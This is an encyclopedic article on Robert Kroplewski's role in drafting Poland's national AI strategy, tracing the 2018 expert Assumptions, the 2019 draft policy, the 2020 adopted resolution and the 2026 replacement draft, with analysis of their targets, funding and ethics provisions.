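# Robert Kroplewski and the drafting of Poland's AI strategy, 2018–2019

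## Kroplewski's post and the expert groups of 2018

Robert Kroplewski is a Polish lawyer who was the digital minister's plenipotentiary for the information society from 2016 to 2024. In 2018 and 2019 he led the team at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) that worked on the country's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). That work produced two texts. Unpaid outside experts wrote the first, the "Assumptions for an AI strategy in Poland" of 9 November 2018 (the Assumptions), as recommendations on which the government could later build a strategy (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce*, 2018). A team from several ministries prepared the second, a draft government policy dated 20 August 2019 and titled "AI Development Policy in Poland for 2019–2027" (the 2019 draft), for public consultation (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Polityka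 Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019–2027*, 2019).

A plenipotentiary is an official whom a minister appoints to act on a named subject. Kroplewski came to the post as a media and technology lawyer. Bruegel's *Robert Kroplewski*, a profile on the Brussels think tank's website, lists his fields as electronic media, privacy, the right to information and telecommunications regulation. He took the post when Anna Streżyńska was minister and still held it under Marek Zagórski, who was minister when the Assumptions appeared. According to Instytut Sobieskiego, a Warsaw think tank that counts him among its experts, he also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) from 2018 to 2020 and on AIGO, an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from 2018 to 2019.

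In March 2019, Kroplewski described the HLEG's two tasks to the Digitisation Council, which advises the Polish minister. According to the Council's minutes, *Protokół z III posiedzenia Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji* (2019), he said the group was to write an ethical guide to AI, and then recommendations on investment policy and possibly on a legal framework. The HLEG published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and its policy and investment recommendations that June. AIGO's work contributed to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which the member governments adopted in May 2019.

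"Trustworthy AI" is the HLEG's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with existing law, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values even where the law does not require it. The HLEG includes robustness, both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. The guidelines deal mainly with ethics and robustness and leave aside the content of existing law. All of these international texts came after the Assumptions, so the Polish experts of 2018 did not have the finished versions. The 2019 draft does use them, and has "Trustworthy AI" in its subtitle.

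### Why Poland began in 2018

In the spring of 2018, while the European Commission was preparing its first general policy paper on AI, the Visegrád Group (Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary) published a joint position, *Stanowisko krajów Grupy Wyszehradzkiej na temat sztucznej inteligencji*. The four governments conceded that Europe, including their own countries, was far behind in a fierce contest for digital leadership. They wanted an EU-wide framework for opening data to innovators in full compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation, a debate on how to fund AI development, new multidisciplinary university programmes and a European AI Observatory involving all interested parties. They also asked the Commission to study how AI in industry would affect the workforce.

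The governments wanted to test AI before regulating it. They proposed common "regulatory sandboxes" at EU level, meaning closed digital environments in which firms try out products on anonymised or simulated data, if need be with selected volunteers and for a limited time, while regulators watch. Regulators would then use the evidence to decide where they needed to step in. The governments rejected experiments in social engineering and the scoring of people with AI, which they had observed in some leading countries and wanted to keep out of Europe "at all costs". They left open what AI is in law, who pays for the damage it causes, who owns the copyright in what it makes, and how a fully automated firm would contribute to social insurance. The position carries no individual's name, so it is not evidence of Kroplewski's own views.

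In April 2018 European governments adopted a declaration of cooperation on AI, which all the EU member states and Norway eventually signed. On 25 April the European Commission published its communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". From June to November the governments' representatives met with the Commission to draft a common plan, as the Council of the European Union (Rada Unii Europejskiej) records in the plan's text. Polish officials therefore had to say what Poland wanted from European AI policy before it had an AI strategy of its own.

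Pressure came from inside the country too. *Przegląd Strategii Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji na Świecie* (2018), published by the Warsaw foundation Fundacja digitalpoland, surveyed the strategies that other states had already adopted. Piotr Mieczkowski and Nell Przybylska, who worked on the survey, also wrote for the ministry's education group, whose appendices include a review of the education plans in foreign AI strategies.

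In May 2018 Jarosław Gowin, deputy prime minister and minister of science and higher education, told the Impact'18 congress that work on a national AI strategy would begin in the autumn. Science in Poland's *Expert: Implementing an AI development strategy is a must* quotes him saying the strategy's assumptions would come from "a group of technological leaders, with the participation of scientists". According to polishscience.pl, he put investment in talented people first in his speech. Dariusz Jemielniak, a management professor at Kozminski University, told Science in Poland that a strategy mattered more to the country than electric cars or a central airport, two of the government's flagship projects at the time.

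Circumstantial evidence suggests that the Assumptions did not result from Gowin's announcement, although his description would fit the groups that the digital ministry convened. The ministry did not wait for the autumn. Kroplewski appeared before the Digitisation Council to discuss AI on 15 June and 20 July 2018, according to Rada do Spraw Cyfryzacji's *Sprawozdanie z działalności Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji za rok 2018*. The experts' text was complete by 9 November. Zagórski's foreword presents the experts as the digital ministry's guests and does not mention Gowin. The list of experts includes officials from six ministries, but none from the science ministry.

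That ministry's state secretary, Piotr Dardziński, presented its own plans for AI at the 2018 congress of PP-RAI, an alliance of Polish AI researchers. The plans included changes to degree courses and support for specialised doctoral studies. The two ministries most likely started separately and joined forces on 26 February 2019, when both signed a memorandum on AI with the ministries responsible for entrepreneurship and for investment.

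### The four groups

The Assumptions do not say when the ministry invited its experts, so the date is uncertain. Zagórski wrote of "many months" of work. Kroplewski told the Digitisation Council on 29 March 2019 that the ministry had begun with a theme called "Industry Plus" and had spent the last eight months on AI specifically. That would mean the work on AI started around the end of July 2018. If so, the groups had about three and a half months. His appearance before the Council in June 2018 suggests that preparations had begun a little earlier.

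The ministry also did not explain how it chose the experts. The foreword says only that the ministry invited the best experts to work for the public good without pay. It may have recruited some of them through the Digitisation Council. Two of the council's members that year, the sociologist Dominik Batorski and the lawyer Roman Bieda, were among the experts, and Bieda chaired the legal half of the ethics and law group.

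The ministry divided the work into four subjects, and for each of them it named its own officials as "ministry experts" alongside the outsiders.

| Group | Chair | Named writers | Ministry experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data economy | Roman Szewczyk (PIAP, a state institute for automation) | Szewczyk | Hubert Romaniec, Elżbieta Kroszczyńska, Paweł Flakiewicz |
| Funding and development | Tomasz Huś (PZU LAB, part of an insurance company) | Huś; three authors of appendices | Robert Kroplewski, Michał Pukaluk |
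| Education | Małgorzata Starczewska-Krzysztoszek (University of Warsaw) and Marta Ponikowska (IBE, a state institute for educational research) | Ten editors; four authors of appendices | Anna Podgórska-Buompane, Jarosław Sekuła, Bogusław Dębski |
| Ethics and law | Sebastian Szymański (University of Warsaw); Roman Bieda (Maruta law firm) for the legal subgroup | Five editors; 24 authors of a legal appendix | Maciej Groń, Agata Zaczek, Robert Kroplewski |

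The document's list of "all external experts" has 181 names. By their stated affiliations, about 75 of them (roughly four in ten) worked for companies or law firms, 35 for universities, 23 for non-governmental organisations and think tanks, 21 for state research institutes, 19 for public bodies and 6 for trade associations. Two gave no affiliation. Samsung had six people on the list, and IBM and the telecoms operator Orange had four each. Civil society groups on the list included Centrum Cyfrowe, which promotes open access to culture and knowledge, and the conservative Klub Jagielloński.

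Some of these people were "external" only in a loose sense. Three worked at the Ministry of Digital Affairs itself, and nine more came from NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity that answered to the ministry. The list also includes Jan Staniłko, an official of the entrepreneurship ministry who later led the 2019 interministerial team jointly with Kroplewski.

The printed list also omits 16 outside contributors who were among the 24 writers of the legal appendix, which takes up nearly a hundred of the document's 240 or so pages. Most of the 16 were practising lawyers or legal academics. Adding them brings the number of outside contributors to at least 197 and raises the share of lawyers and legal academics in the group.

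It is hard to tell from a list this long who shaped the text. Group 1, on the data economy, is the clearest case. Szewczyk sent everyone in the group a questionnaire, and the members then debated the issues in discussions and by e-mail. He sorted the results by time horizon (up to two years, up to six, and up to twelve, which meant 2030) and wrote a seven-page report under his name alone. For the longest horizon, he acknowledged that nobody could predict the opportunities and threats with confidence, and advised the government to keep watch and adjust. Huś was also the only named author of the main report on funding. The education report and the ethics and law report had editorial teams, so more people worked directly on their wording.

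### What the ministry credited to Kroplewski

Every page of recommendations begins with the same statement that people with an interest in Polish AI prepared them unpaid, "at the invitation and under the direction" of the ministry. Zagórski called the same people independent. Both descriptions can be true, but it is hard to tell how closely the ministry directed the work.

The ministry credits its own staff after the list of outside experts. It describes its AI team as working under the direction of Robert Kroplewski, plenipotentiary for the information society. It also lists him as one of two ministry experts for funding and development and one of three for ethics and law. The ministry does not explain what these experts did; they may have drafted text, commented or only attended meetings. It does not name Kroplewski as a chair, editor or author of any group's report or appendix. The document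 ends with an action plan for 2018–2019, which the ministry issued as its own work without naming an author.

Maciej Groń, a lawyer who directed the ministry's international policy department, held a position parallel to Kroplewski's. He ran the AI strand of Paperless/Cashless, a government programme for replacing paper documents and cash with digital alternatives. Both men were ministry experts for ethics and law, and Groń also represented Poland in the Commission's high-level group on the Digital Single Market. Unlike Kroplewski, he co-wrote the legal appendix, with 23 others, so the appendix is the part of the Assumptions that a senior ministry official is documented as having helped write. The credits do not show how the two men divided their responsibilities, or whether Groń's strand reported to Kroplewski's team.

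No interview, article or speech from 2018 in which Kroplewski described this work has been found. The Digitisation Council's annual report lists the subjects of his two appearances that summer, but not what he said. The June subject was "Artificial Intelligence", and the July subject was the development of AI in Poland together with an "internet tax".

Kroplewski gave his earliest substantial account of the work to the Council in March 2019, and it survives only as a secretary's summary in the minutes. In it, he credited the four working groups with producing "social assumptions" for a strategy under the ministry's direction, and claimed no part of the text for himself. He noted that Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United States already had strategies. Poland's was still in preparation, which he attributed to careful thought and to studying how the other players behaved.

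## The August 2019 draft policy and its view of AI

On 26 February 2019, three and a half months after the experts completed the Assumptions, four ministers signed a memorandum on AI that set up an interministerial team to write a policy. They were the ministers for digital affairs, entrepreneurship and technology, science and higher education, and investment and development. Kroplewski led the team jointly with Jan Filip Staniłko, director of the innovation department at the Ministry of Entrepreneurship and Technology.

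The draft that Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji released for consultation names twelve other members of the team. Six of them had been the ministry's own experts in the 2018 groups: Paweł Flakiewicz, Elżbieta Kroszczyńska, Anna Podgórska (apparently the Podgórska-Buompane of the earlier list), Michał Pukaluk, Hubert Romaniec and Agata Zaczek. Maciej Groń, the senior official who had co-written the legal appendix to the Assumptions, is not on the draft's list.

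The team took a good deal directly from the outside experts. It credited the funding group with the estimates of how much money, how many firms and how many specialists Poland needed, and based its table of people to train on the education group's work. It also kept two of the ethics and law group's proposals by name. The newer material came mostly from abroad, above all from the HLEG and the OECD, whose texts had appeared that spring. The drafters meant the policy to form part of a planned national productivity strategy, which helps explain why so much of it concerns industry.

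The chapters are unsigned. Table captions credit Staniłko's ministry with the table on services for industry, and Kroplewski's with those on education and the comparison of people and machines in the ethics annex. The captions are weak evidence of who wrote the surrounding text, so the views below are the team's unless stated otherwise.

### Autonomy, competition and dependence

The subtitle reads "Trustworthy AI: autonomy and competition", followed by "+PL", a brand intended to make Polish AI known abroad. "Autonomy" refers to individuals. The policy aimed to strengthen people's awareness and independence in dealing with digital machines, so that they would continue to make their own conscious choices. "Competition" means fair competition, at home and internationally, in an economy where global platforms gather enormous stores of data.

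The draft policy was equally concerned with the independence of the state. It argued that if Poland did not invest in AI, it would come to depend deeply on foreign suppliers and become a "raw-material" country, providing data to others who knew how to turn it into valuable products. The draft also aimed to stop foreign platforms from moving value created in Poland out of reach of Polish tax. But it started from the assumption that no EU member state could develop AI by itself, and Poland was to support the EU's ambition to become the world's third AI power.

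The draft policy based its case for building AI rather than buying it partly on figures for Polish software firms. Poland had 62,000 firms in programming and IT consulting, the fourth-highest number in Europe, but their average turnover was only about €180,000 a year, an eighth of the German average. Polish programmers earned well but mostly wrote code for products that firms elsewhere designed and sold. The draft warned that the sector could face a serious crisis once intelligent software began to write software. The aim was for firms to use the arrival of AI to develop their own products before then.

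They responded to the platforms by proposing to open up data. They wanted unprocessed machine data treated as a common good that, like mathematical equations, falls outside intellectual property law, and they opposed any new right of ownership over it. Companies that received public support for introducing AI would have to contribute data to public stores. The draft is inconsistent about trade secrets. The main text calls for guidelines that would exclude digital data, especially raw data, from trade secrecy, while the annex on data policy exempts legally protected trade secrets from the common-good rule. A manufacturer could not have told from the draft which provision applied to the readings from its own machines.

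### A definition taken from the HLEG and AIGO

The draft policy gave no legal definition of AI, because a bad one might hold the technology back and damage Polish competitiveness. It adopted technical definitions from the two international expert groups on which Kroplewski sat.

AIGO's definition covers machine-based systems that can influence an environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. Such a system has sensors that collect raw data from the environment, a model that works out a result from the data, and actuators that act on the result. People can serve as the sensors or the actuators, so a program that only advises an official still counts as AI.

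The HLEG's definition describes software, and possibly hardware, that people have designed to pursue a goal. The system perceives its surroundings through data, interprets the data and decides on the best action. It can follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model, and it may adjust its behaviour by analysing the effects of its earlier actions. The HLEG found "intelligence" too vague a term even for humans, so it relied on rationality, the ability to choose the best action for a goal with the resources available. Neither definition depends on whether a machine thinks or understands.

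### What the ethics annex adds

The ethics annex starts with whether AI can think, a question the definitions leave out. The drafters wrote that AI processes information but cannot think, and that a robot cannot form a real social relationship outside the narrow procedures it follows. They quoted a 2006 remark, which they attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that AI is "dead" because nobody has made progress in understanding human intelligence. They added that people have made no noticeable progress in understanding how AI works either. They concluded that the central challenge is the relation between human autonomy and the automation of machines that learn.

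Much of what follows summarises the HLEG's guidelines, including their four principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The Polish drafters mainly added a foundation in human dignity. Article 30 of Poland's constitution makes dignity the source of all rights and freedoms, and the drafters considered this a broader standard than the one in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They ranked the values that AI must respect, with dignity first, followed by human and fundamental rights, the law in force, the ethical rules for trustworthy AI, and safety and cybersecurity. They accepted that other principles might have to be compromised in a particular case, but ruled out any compromise on dignity.

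The drafters derived from dignity a rule that humans take precedence over machines. They held that a person is a moral subject, and that AI must not reduce anyone to an object to be managed, sorted or manipulated. They also argued on practical grounds that bias and other faults in AI systems were so frequent and serious that people should expect them and keep the means to correct them. The legal chapters apply the same rule. Poland would oppose granting AI citizenship or legal personality, partly because that would place machines above animals, and responsibility would stay with people and the organisations they run. The drafters preferred strict liability as the starting point for compensation, under which the owner or operator of a machine pays for the damage and the victim does not have to prove exactly how the algorithm caused it.

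The annex calls for a "white list" of behaviour that a system must always follow, a "black list" of behaviour it must never show, and a mechanism for shutting a system down safely in an emergency. These three technical safeguards closely follow the HLEG's guidelines. The drafters added a planned academic body for ethics and law, which would write the lists.

In the legal annex, the drafters kept ETAI, the experts' scheme for assessing the ethics of publicly funded AI projects, including its repeated assessments over the life of a project. In a single sentence, they also extended it to all other AI systems made or used in Poland. That would have turned a condition on public money into something close to a general review of AI, including foreign products. They did not explain who would carry out so many assessments or what would happen to a private system that failed. The drafters also kept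 PILESAS, the experts' list of seven qualities for the government's work on AI ethics and law, and now recommended it to everyone involved in AI.

### Risks and general intelligence

The drafters expected AI to eliminate a very large number of routine jobs. They cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could automate 49% of working time in Poland by 2030. Drivers, shop assistants and call-centre staff would be affected first, followed by office workers such as accountants. They also cited a forecast by another consultancy, Gartner, that 130 new jobs would appear for every 100 lost, but feared that the new ones would arise in the countries that build AI. They based this fear on the earlier IT revolution, which took work from many countries and created it in India and Poland. The analogy is reasonable, but they did not estimate how many jobs Poland might lose this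 way.

They saw a similar danger that AI could transfer wealth to the countries and multinational organisations best able to build and control it. The risks to individuals included loss of privacy, discrimination and decisions that nobody explains to the people affected. The drafters listed facial recognition, autonomous weapons and plans to build "replicators", presumably machines that copy themselves, as uses that were already ethically doubtful. They did not explain the replicators or mention them again.

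The drafters were sceptical about general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities on a human scale. They wrote that humanity was a long way from it and would first need a non-deterministic computing architecture, but they gave no source for this and did not describe such an architecture. The remark introduces a 2016 World Economic Forum table on the past and future development of AI. The drafters highlighted its forecast that people would be less and less involved in both training and using AI, especially after 2030.

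They did not connect that forecast with any danger of losing control, and the draft does not discuss AI systems that escape human control, resist correction or pursue their own aims. In the nearest passage, which concerns liability, the drafters noted that a device that learns may begin to act in ways that are unpredictable, or even unwanted by the person who started it. They treated this as a problem of who should pay for the damage. The emergency shutdown appears in a passage about security, with an attack as the example, along with a requirement that the system be easy to restart. The drafters did care about human control, but in connection with dignity, faulty decisions and cyberattacks.

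### Kroplewski's own slides

The annex's argument about autonomy also appears under Kroplewski's own name in *Autonomia kontra automatyzacja* ("Autonomy versus automation"), slides from a file dated November 2020. He repeated the annex's opening almost word for word, from the claim that AI cannot think to the conclusion about autonomy and automation. He softened the draft's suggestion that transferring every component of a human being to a machine may be a "technological utopia", questioning only whether it is possible. He also reused the Minsky remark and the draft's quotations from the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem and from *Homo electronicus* by Włodzimierz Sedlak, a Polish priest and scientist.

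Kroplewski may have written the annex, but its overlap with the slides does not prove it. The slides date from more than a year after the draft, and they also repeat a passage from the draft's opening chapter on how the field of AI developed, and a map of ethics initiatives that the draft credits to the ministry as a translation. He evidently drew freely on the team's material, so the shared text could be his or a colleague's. The overlap does show that he was willing to present this view of AI as his own.

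In other slides, Kroplewski went further than the draft, which notes that civilisations and economic blocs hold different ethical systems and compete over them. He linked this to the Polish historian Feliks Koneczny, who classified civilisations by their attitude to five values: goodness, truth, health, prosperity and beauty. Kroplewski characterised Europe by humanism, individualism and freedom, Russia by dependence and isolation, and China by the efficiency of one-party or one-man rule (his word, *monowładza*, can mean either). He described corporations as offering "services, not values". The government text uses none of these labels, and they may never have been proposed for it.

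He also proposed an "open innovation framework" for AI. It starts with the three components of trustworthy AI and adds freedom to innovate and human autonomy and creativity. He listed competition and cooperation between competitors as well, a pairing very close to the one in the draft's subtitle. The slides set out what he thought AI policy should protect much more fully than his remarks to the Digitisation Council in March 2019 did.

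### The planned "ecosystem"

To put all this into practice, the drafters wanted to create an AI "ecosystem" that depended on nine factors:

1. organisation and management
2. knowledge and skills
3. data
4. funding for social programmes, science, research, deployment and technology transfer
5. infrastructure
6. technical and organisational standards
7. ethics
8. law
9. international cooperation

They gave the work to a mixture of existing and new bodies.

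| Body | Planned role |
|---|---|
| Committee of the Council of Ministers for Digital Affairs | Run the policy, review progress and propose legislation |
| Future Industry Platform | Help firms adopt digital technology and coordinate the innovation hubs |
| Digital Innovation Hubs | Connect firms, researchers and investors within an industry or region |
| Learning factories | Bring industry, researchers and students together to learn on working equipment, with at least one site in every province |
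| Virtual Research Institutes | Unite AI researchers from different universities, with state and private money |
| CyberSecAI centre at NASK | Respond to attacks on AI systems and certify security procedures |
| Virtual Chair of Ethics and Law | Advise the government and work out ETAI |
| AI Observatory for the Labour Market | Follow the effects on jobs and recommend legislation, possibly including a tax on robots |
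| Observatory of International AI Policy and Digital Transformation | Follow foreign and international rules and coordinate Poland's initiatives |

The draft policy also included GovTech Polska, an existing programme through which public bodies seek technical solutions from small firms, start-ups and researchers. Testing would take place in regulatory sandboxes, where a curator appointed by the ministry could intervene at any stage.

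Kroplewski's ministry would have gained a good deal from this arrangement. The digital minister was to chair the committee, the ethics and law body would be attached to his ministry, and NASK, which reported to the ministry, would also set the technical standard for sharing industrial data. The Ministry of Entrepreneurship and Technology had its own interest in the industrial bodies.

Parts of the plan were unfinished. It calls for at least one Virtual Research Institute in the main text but three in the summary. An annex also reproduces a different structure, taken from the experts' funding group, with a "leader" each for venture capital, start-up support, computing, research, government and data. The drafters left the choice of leaders for later. A team attached to the digital affairs committee was to coordinate the whole arrangement, supported by the foundation that ran the Future Industry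 Platform. The innovation hubs were also to take part.

English-language readers learned of the draft partly through the February 2020 report on Poland in the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*. The report is a useful summary but departs from the Polish text in places. For example, it describes the ethics and law body as part of the Virtual Research Institute, and the policy reviews as yearly, whereas the drafters wrote only of periodic reviews.

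### What the targets measure

The best-known target is for more than 700 firms developing AI by 2025, excluding those that only use it. The target comes from the funding group's analysis, which allowed for three out of four firms failing within their first five years. The wording does not make clear whether the 700 firms were to be operating in 2025 or just founded by then. If it means firms founded, fewer than 200 might survive.

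The draft policy also aimed for Poland to join the top 20–25% of countries building AI, but it did not name a ranking to measure this. A nearby chart compares countries by the number of AI firms per million inhabitants, using data from the consultancy Roland Berger, and that may be the intended measure.

The draft concludes from this goal that AI-building firms "must" grow almost 25 times by 2025 to become productive. As written, the figure refers to the size of the firms, but the draft gives no starting value and does not specify whether size means staff or revenue. Growth in the whole sector would fit the surrounding argument better, but the text does not support reading the figure as a 25-fold increase in the number of firms.

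Public and private sources together already planned to put PLN 1.8 billion into building AI up to 2023. This sum includes money from the Polish Development Fund, the state agency for enterprise development, EU programmes and private venture capital, so it was not a promise of new government spending. The funding group estimated the need at about PLN 9.5 billion, or roughly 0.5% of GDP, excluding basic research and education. The draft puts the shortfall at about PLN 7.9 billion, although the difference between the two sums is only PLN 7.7 billion. On either calculation, the planned funding covered less than a fifth of what Poland needed to reach the targets.

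To create demand, the drafters wanted every ministry, the bodies under it and every local authority to spend at least 10% of their public procurement budgets on AI, as a general rule. The European Commission reported this as 10% of the "budgets of governmental entities", which would be a far larger commitment because procurement budgets exclude costs such as officials' salaries and pensions. Even so, a small rural council would have had to find a use for AI in a tenth of its purchases, and flagship projects would have needed additional money.

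## The public consultation and what the government adopted

The ministry accepted comments on the draft of 20 August 2019 until 9 September. This gave the public at most 20 days, partly during the summer holidays, to respond to a long text that ranged from industrial data to constitutional law.

No list of respondents, collection of their comments or reply from the ministry has come to light. Industry chambers, non-governmental organisations, universities and the ombudsman may have responded, but there is no evidence of who did or what they objected to. The policy the government adopted differs from the draft in many ways. Without the comments, nobody can tell which changes came from the consultation and which came from other ministries, the events of 2020 or the drafters changing their minds.

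### From the draft to resolution 196

The government had planned to approve the policy in early 2020, but the Committee of the Council of Ministers for Digital Affairs did not adopt a revised draft until that September. The draft was still going through government procedures at the end of November, when Kasia Söderlund of Lund University published *AI policy in Poland* (2020), a comparison of the Polish texts. The full Council of Ministers (Rada Ministrów, the Polish cabinet) adopted the policy on 28 December 2020. The reason for the delay is not documented. The pandemic may have caused it, but the adopted text mentions the pandemic mainly as something that was speeding up digitalisation.

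The resolution, Rada Ministrów's *Uchwała nr 196* (2021), required the minister responsible for digital affairs to carry out the policy and report to the Council of Ministers by 1 September each year on the previous year's work. This was firmer than the 2019 draft, which provided only for periodic reviews. A task force at the digital affairs committee was to propose action plans, priority projects and timetables. The policy did not cover the state's own activities in national security and defence.

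The Council of Ministers' *Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020* (2020) replaced the draft's nine factors with six areas: society, innovative companies, science, education, international cooperation and the public sector. Each area has goals for 2023, 2027 and later years, with lists of "tools" for reaching the nearer ones. The six areas correspond more closely to the people and institutions that would have to act than the nine factors did, which were mostly things AI development needs, such as data, funding and infrastructure.

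The lists of partners are so long that it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. The chapter on companies lists 21, from the Ministry of Finance to the social insurance institution. Few of the tools have a particular body in charge, and none has a stated cost. Ethics and law had been two of the nine factors, but the provisions on them are now spread over several chapters.

### Fewer numbers

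The Council of Ministers dropped or loosened the best-known targets of the 2019 draft.

| Subject | 2019 draft | 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Firms developing AI | More than 700 by 2025 | An increase by 2027, with no number |
| Poland's place among countries building AI | Top 20–25% | Top 25%, as a goal for after 2027 |
| Public purchasing | At least 10% of procurement budgets on AI, as a general rule | More purchases of AI by 2023, with no number |

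It added some long-term goals of its own. Poland was to enter the top ten of the AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights, and to have at least one globally recognised AI company. Polish scientists and inventors were to exceed the OECD average in leading AI publications and in patents. None of the goals for 2023 or 2027 is numerical, so the government would have had trouble showing in 2023 whether it was on course.

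The policy lists 20 programmes that could pay for AI projects, worth about PLN 9.2 billion in total. This sum is not comparable to the PLN 9.5 billion that the experts' funding group had said Poland needed, because most of the programmes supported innovation in general. The two largest, at about PLN 2.5 billion each, were for new energy technology and for venture capital. Only three were specifically for AI: research on machine learning problems, training for AI specialists, and doctorates done jointly with employers. They add up to PLN 968 million, roughly a tenth of the total. Some of the venture capital may also be counted twice, because one fund appears in two entries.

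### Ethical review and dignity

ETAI, the experts' ethical assessment scheme, does not appear in any of the six chapters. The nearest equivalent in the Council of Ministers' text is a rule that public authorities would have to complete a self-assessment before using an algorithm. It would cover possible errors (including bias), who was responsible for the system, and what the authority had done to prevent harm. The Council also wanted people to be able to get an explanation of decisions made with the help of AI and to appeal against them.

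Unlike ETAI, which was a check on projects the state funds, the self-assessment is a check on systems the state uses. A company developing AI with a public grant would not have faced it unless an authority used its product. For AI outside the administration, the Council relied on softer measures, such as grants for research on ethics, work on methods of independent auditing, and pilot risk assessments. It pointed to ALTAI, a checklist based on the HLEG's guidelines, as one way to test whether a system is trustworthy.

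The policy kept more of the language of dignity. Its overall aim was to help society, companies, researchers and public administration benefit from AI while protecting human dignity and fair competition. By 2027 the government and outside experts were to write a code of ethics for AI that took account of the constitution's article on dignity, as the 2019 drafters had done. The Council also adopted the HLEG's idea of trustworthy AI and wanted Polish representatives to keep raising dignity and human rights in international organisations.

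The English translation is unreliable on this subject. The Polish original, Rada Ministrów's *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* (2020), requires AI always to serve the human being and put that person's dignity and rights first. The translators replaced the human being with "humanity at large" and placed rights before dignity. They also listed North Korea, presumably meaning South Korea, among the countries with which Poland wanted permanent cooperation on AI.

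Much of the philosophy behind the 2019 draft is missing from the six chapters. They contain no ranking of values, no rule against compromising on dignity and no discussion of whether a machine can think. One remnant is a quotation about consciousness from Włodzimierz Sedlak, whom both the 2019 drafters and Kroplewski quoted. It is set apart from the text at the end of the chapter on the public sector. The education chapter also has a standalone quotation, Stephen Hawking's warning that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history. The Council discussed the dangers of unemployment, discrimination, disinformation and faulty decisions, but did not take up Hawking's warning.

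Söderlund compared the Assumptions, the 2019 draft and the September 2020 draft, and saw more continuity than change. Söderlund found that ethical principles were already prominent in the first text, and that the EU's and OECD's concepts of trustworthy AI did much to shape the strategy. Söderlund inferred that Polish policymakers had taken ethics seriously throughout.

The finding about the Assumptions matters because the experts finished them before the HLEG and the OECD published their principles, so Poland's interest in the subject was not just a response to those texts. The inference about policymakers is weaker. Söderlund worked almost entirely from the three documents, with a few references to preparatory papers and government websites. Such sources can show how much the drafters wrote about ethics, but not how much they were prepared to enforce. For example, the adopted policy contains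 a good deal about trustworthy AI, but its chapters leave out ETAI, the most demanding check that the experts had proposed.

### How the policy fared

The government carried out some of the plan. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, records two steps from 2021. One was AI4Youth, a project with a budget of just over €400,000 that trained secondary-school teachers and pupils in AI and held a competition for the best pupil project. The other was a government web portal with information and examples of good practice. Both match goals in the policy, but they are small compared with its aim of making Poland an internationally recognised leader.

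The Polish chamber of IT and telecoms companies, PIIT, gave a harsher assessment in June 2025, when it commented on the first draft of a replacement policy. In *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025), PIIT wrote that critics of the earlier policy had objected mainly to its weak execution. It did not name the critics or give examples. It gave some credit to the GovTech Polska programme, which by the chamber's count had held more than 20 competitions and introduced AI into public administration.

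PIIT's main complaint was that the new draft contained no critical analysis of the old policy, so nobody could learn from it. The chamber wanted to know how many companies had received support, how much investment and how many jobs had followed, and which initiatives had failed. It also asked whether the task force at the digital affairs committee was working at all. PIIT mentioned that someone had summarized the old policy many months earlier, so some kind of review may exist.

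PIIT's members would benefit from more public spending on AI, and it asked for at least 0.5% of GDP over five years, or about PLN 15 billion. In 2018 the experts' funding group had arrived at roughly the same share of GDP. Still, the criticism of execution fits the policy's design, which has long lists of partners and lacks numbers for 2023.

According to Eurostat data that the ministry later included in its draft, 5.9% of Polish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, compared with 13.5% across the EU. Only Romania had a lower share. Poland remained far from the policy's goals, though these figures don't measure what difference the policy made.

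### The replacement

The ministry presented a revised version of the replacement in the second half of November 2025. According to Brandsit's *What's next for AI*, this version took account of comments from the public consultation. A further version followed on 15 April 2026, with a draft resolution that would repeal resolution 196 (Rada Ministrów, *W sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku”*, 2026). That day Standerski (2026), the state secretary at the ministry, asked 27 institutions for comments, including the ombudsman and the data protection authority. They had 30 days to respond, whereas in 2019 the public had 20 days to comment on a text it had not seen before.

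Companies were still asking for a more practical document that June. Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026) reported that the industry association AI Chamber wanted tax relief for firms that introduce AI and a short operational plan that entrepreneurs could understand. Two days later the Council of Ministers adopted a national digital strategy, *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (Rada Ministrów, 2026), which is separate from the new AI policy. No report of the government adopting the AI policy had come to light by early December 2026, so resolution 196 was apparently still in force.

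Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Uzasadnienie*, the official justification for the draft resolution, says the old policy needed replacing because the technology and its regulation had changed greatly since 2020, above all through the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under the draft, the minister would have to publish a progress report by the end of March each year, and tables of indicators would name the bodies responsible. These provisions answer part of the criticism about execution. However, the resolution would have no direct effect on the state budget, so the new plans would depend on existing programmes and later funding decisions.

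The April draft, Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r.*, restores numerical targets. By 2030, at least 80% of bodies carrying out public tasks should be using AI, and at least 1,000 should have tried out PLLuM, a Polish language model. AI should help shorten court proceedings by at least 30%. At least 50 companies a year should test products in regulatory sandboxes, for which PIIT had found no target in the June 2025 draft.

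Some of the targets look doubtful. The drafters want at least 34% of small and medium-sized companies to use AI by 2030. Elsewhere in the document, they project that only 6.8% of companies will do so on the present course, and compare this with a target of 10%. They do not explain how the two targets fit together. Their goal for Oxford Insights' readiness index is more modest than the 2020 policy's. Poland stood 34th out of 188 countries, and they now aim for a secure place in the top twenty instead of the top ten.

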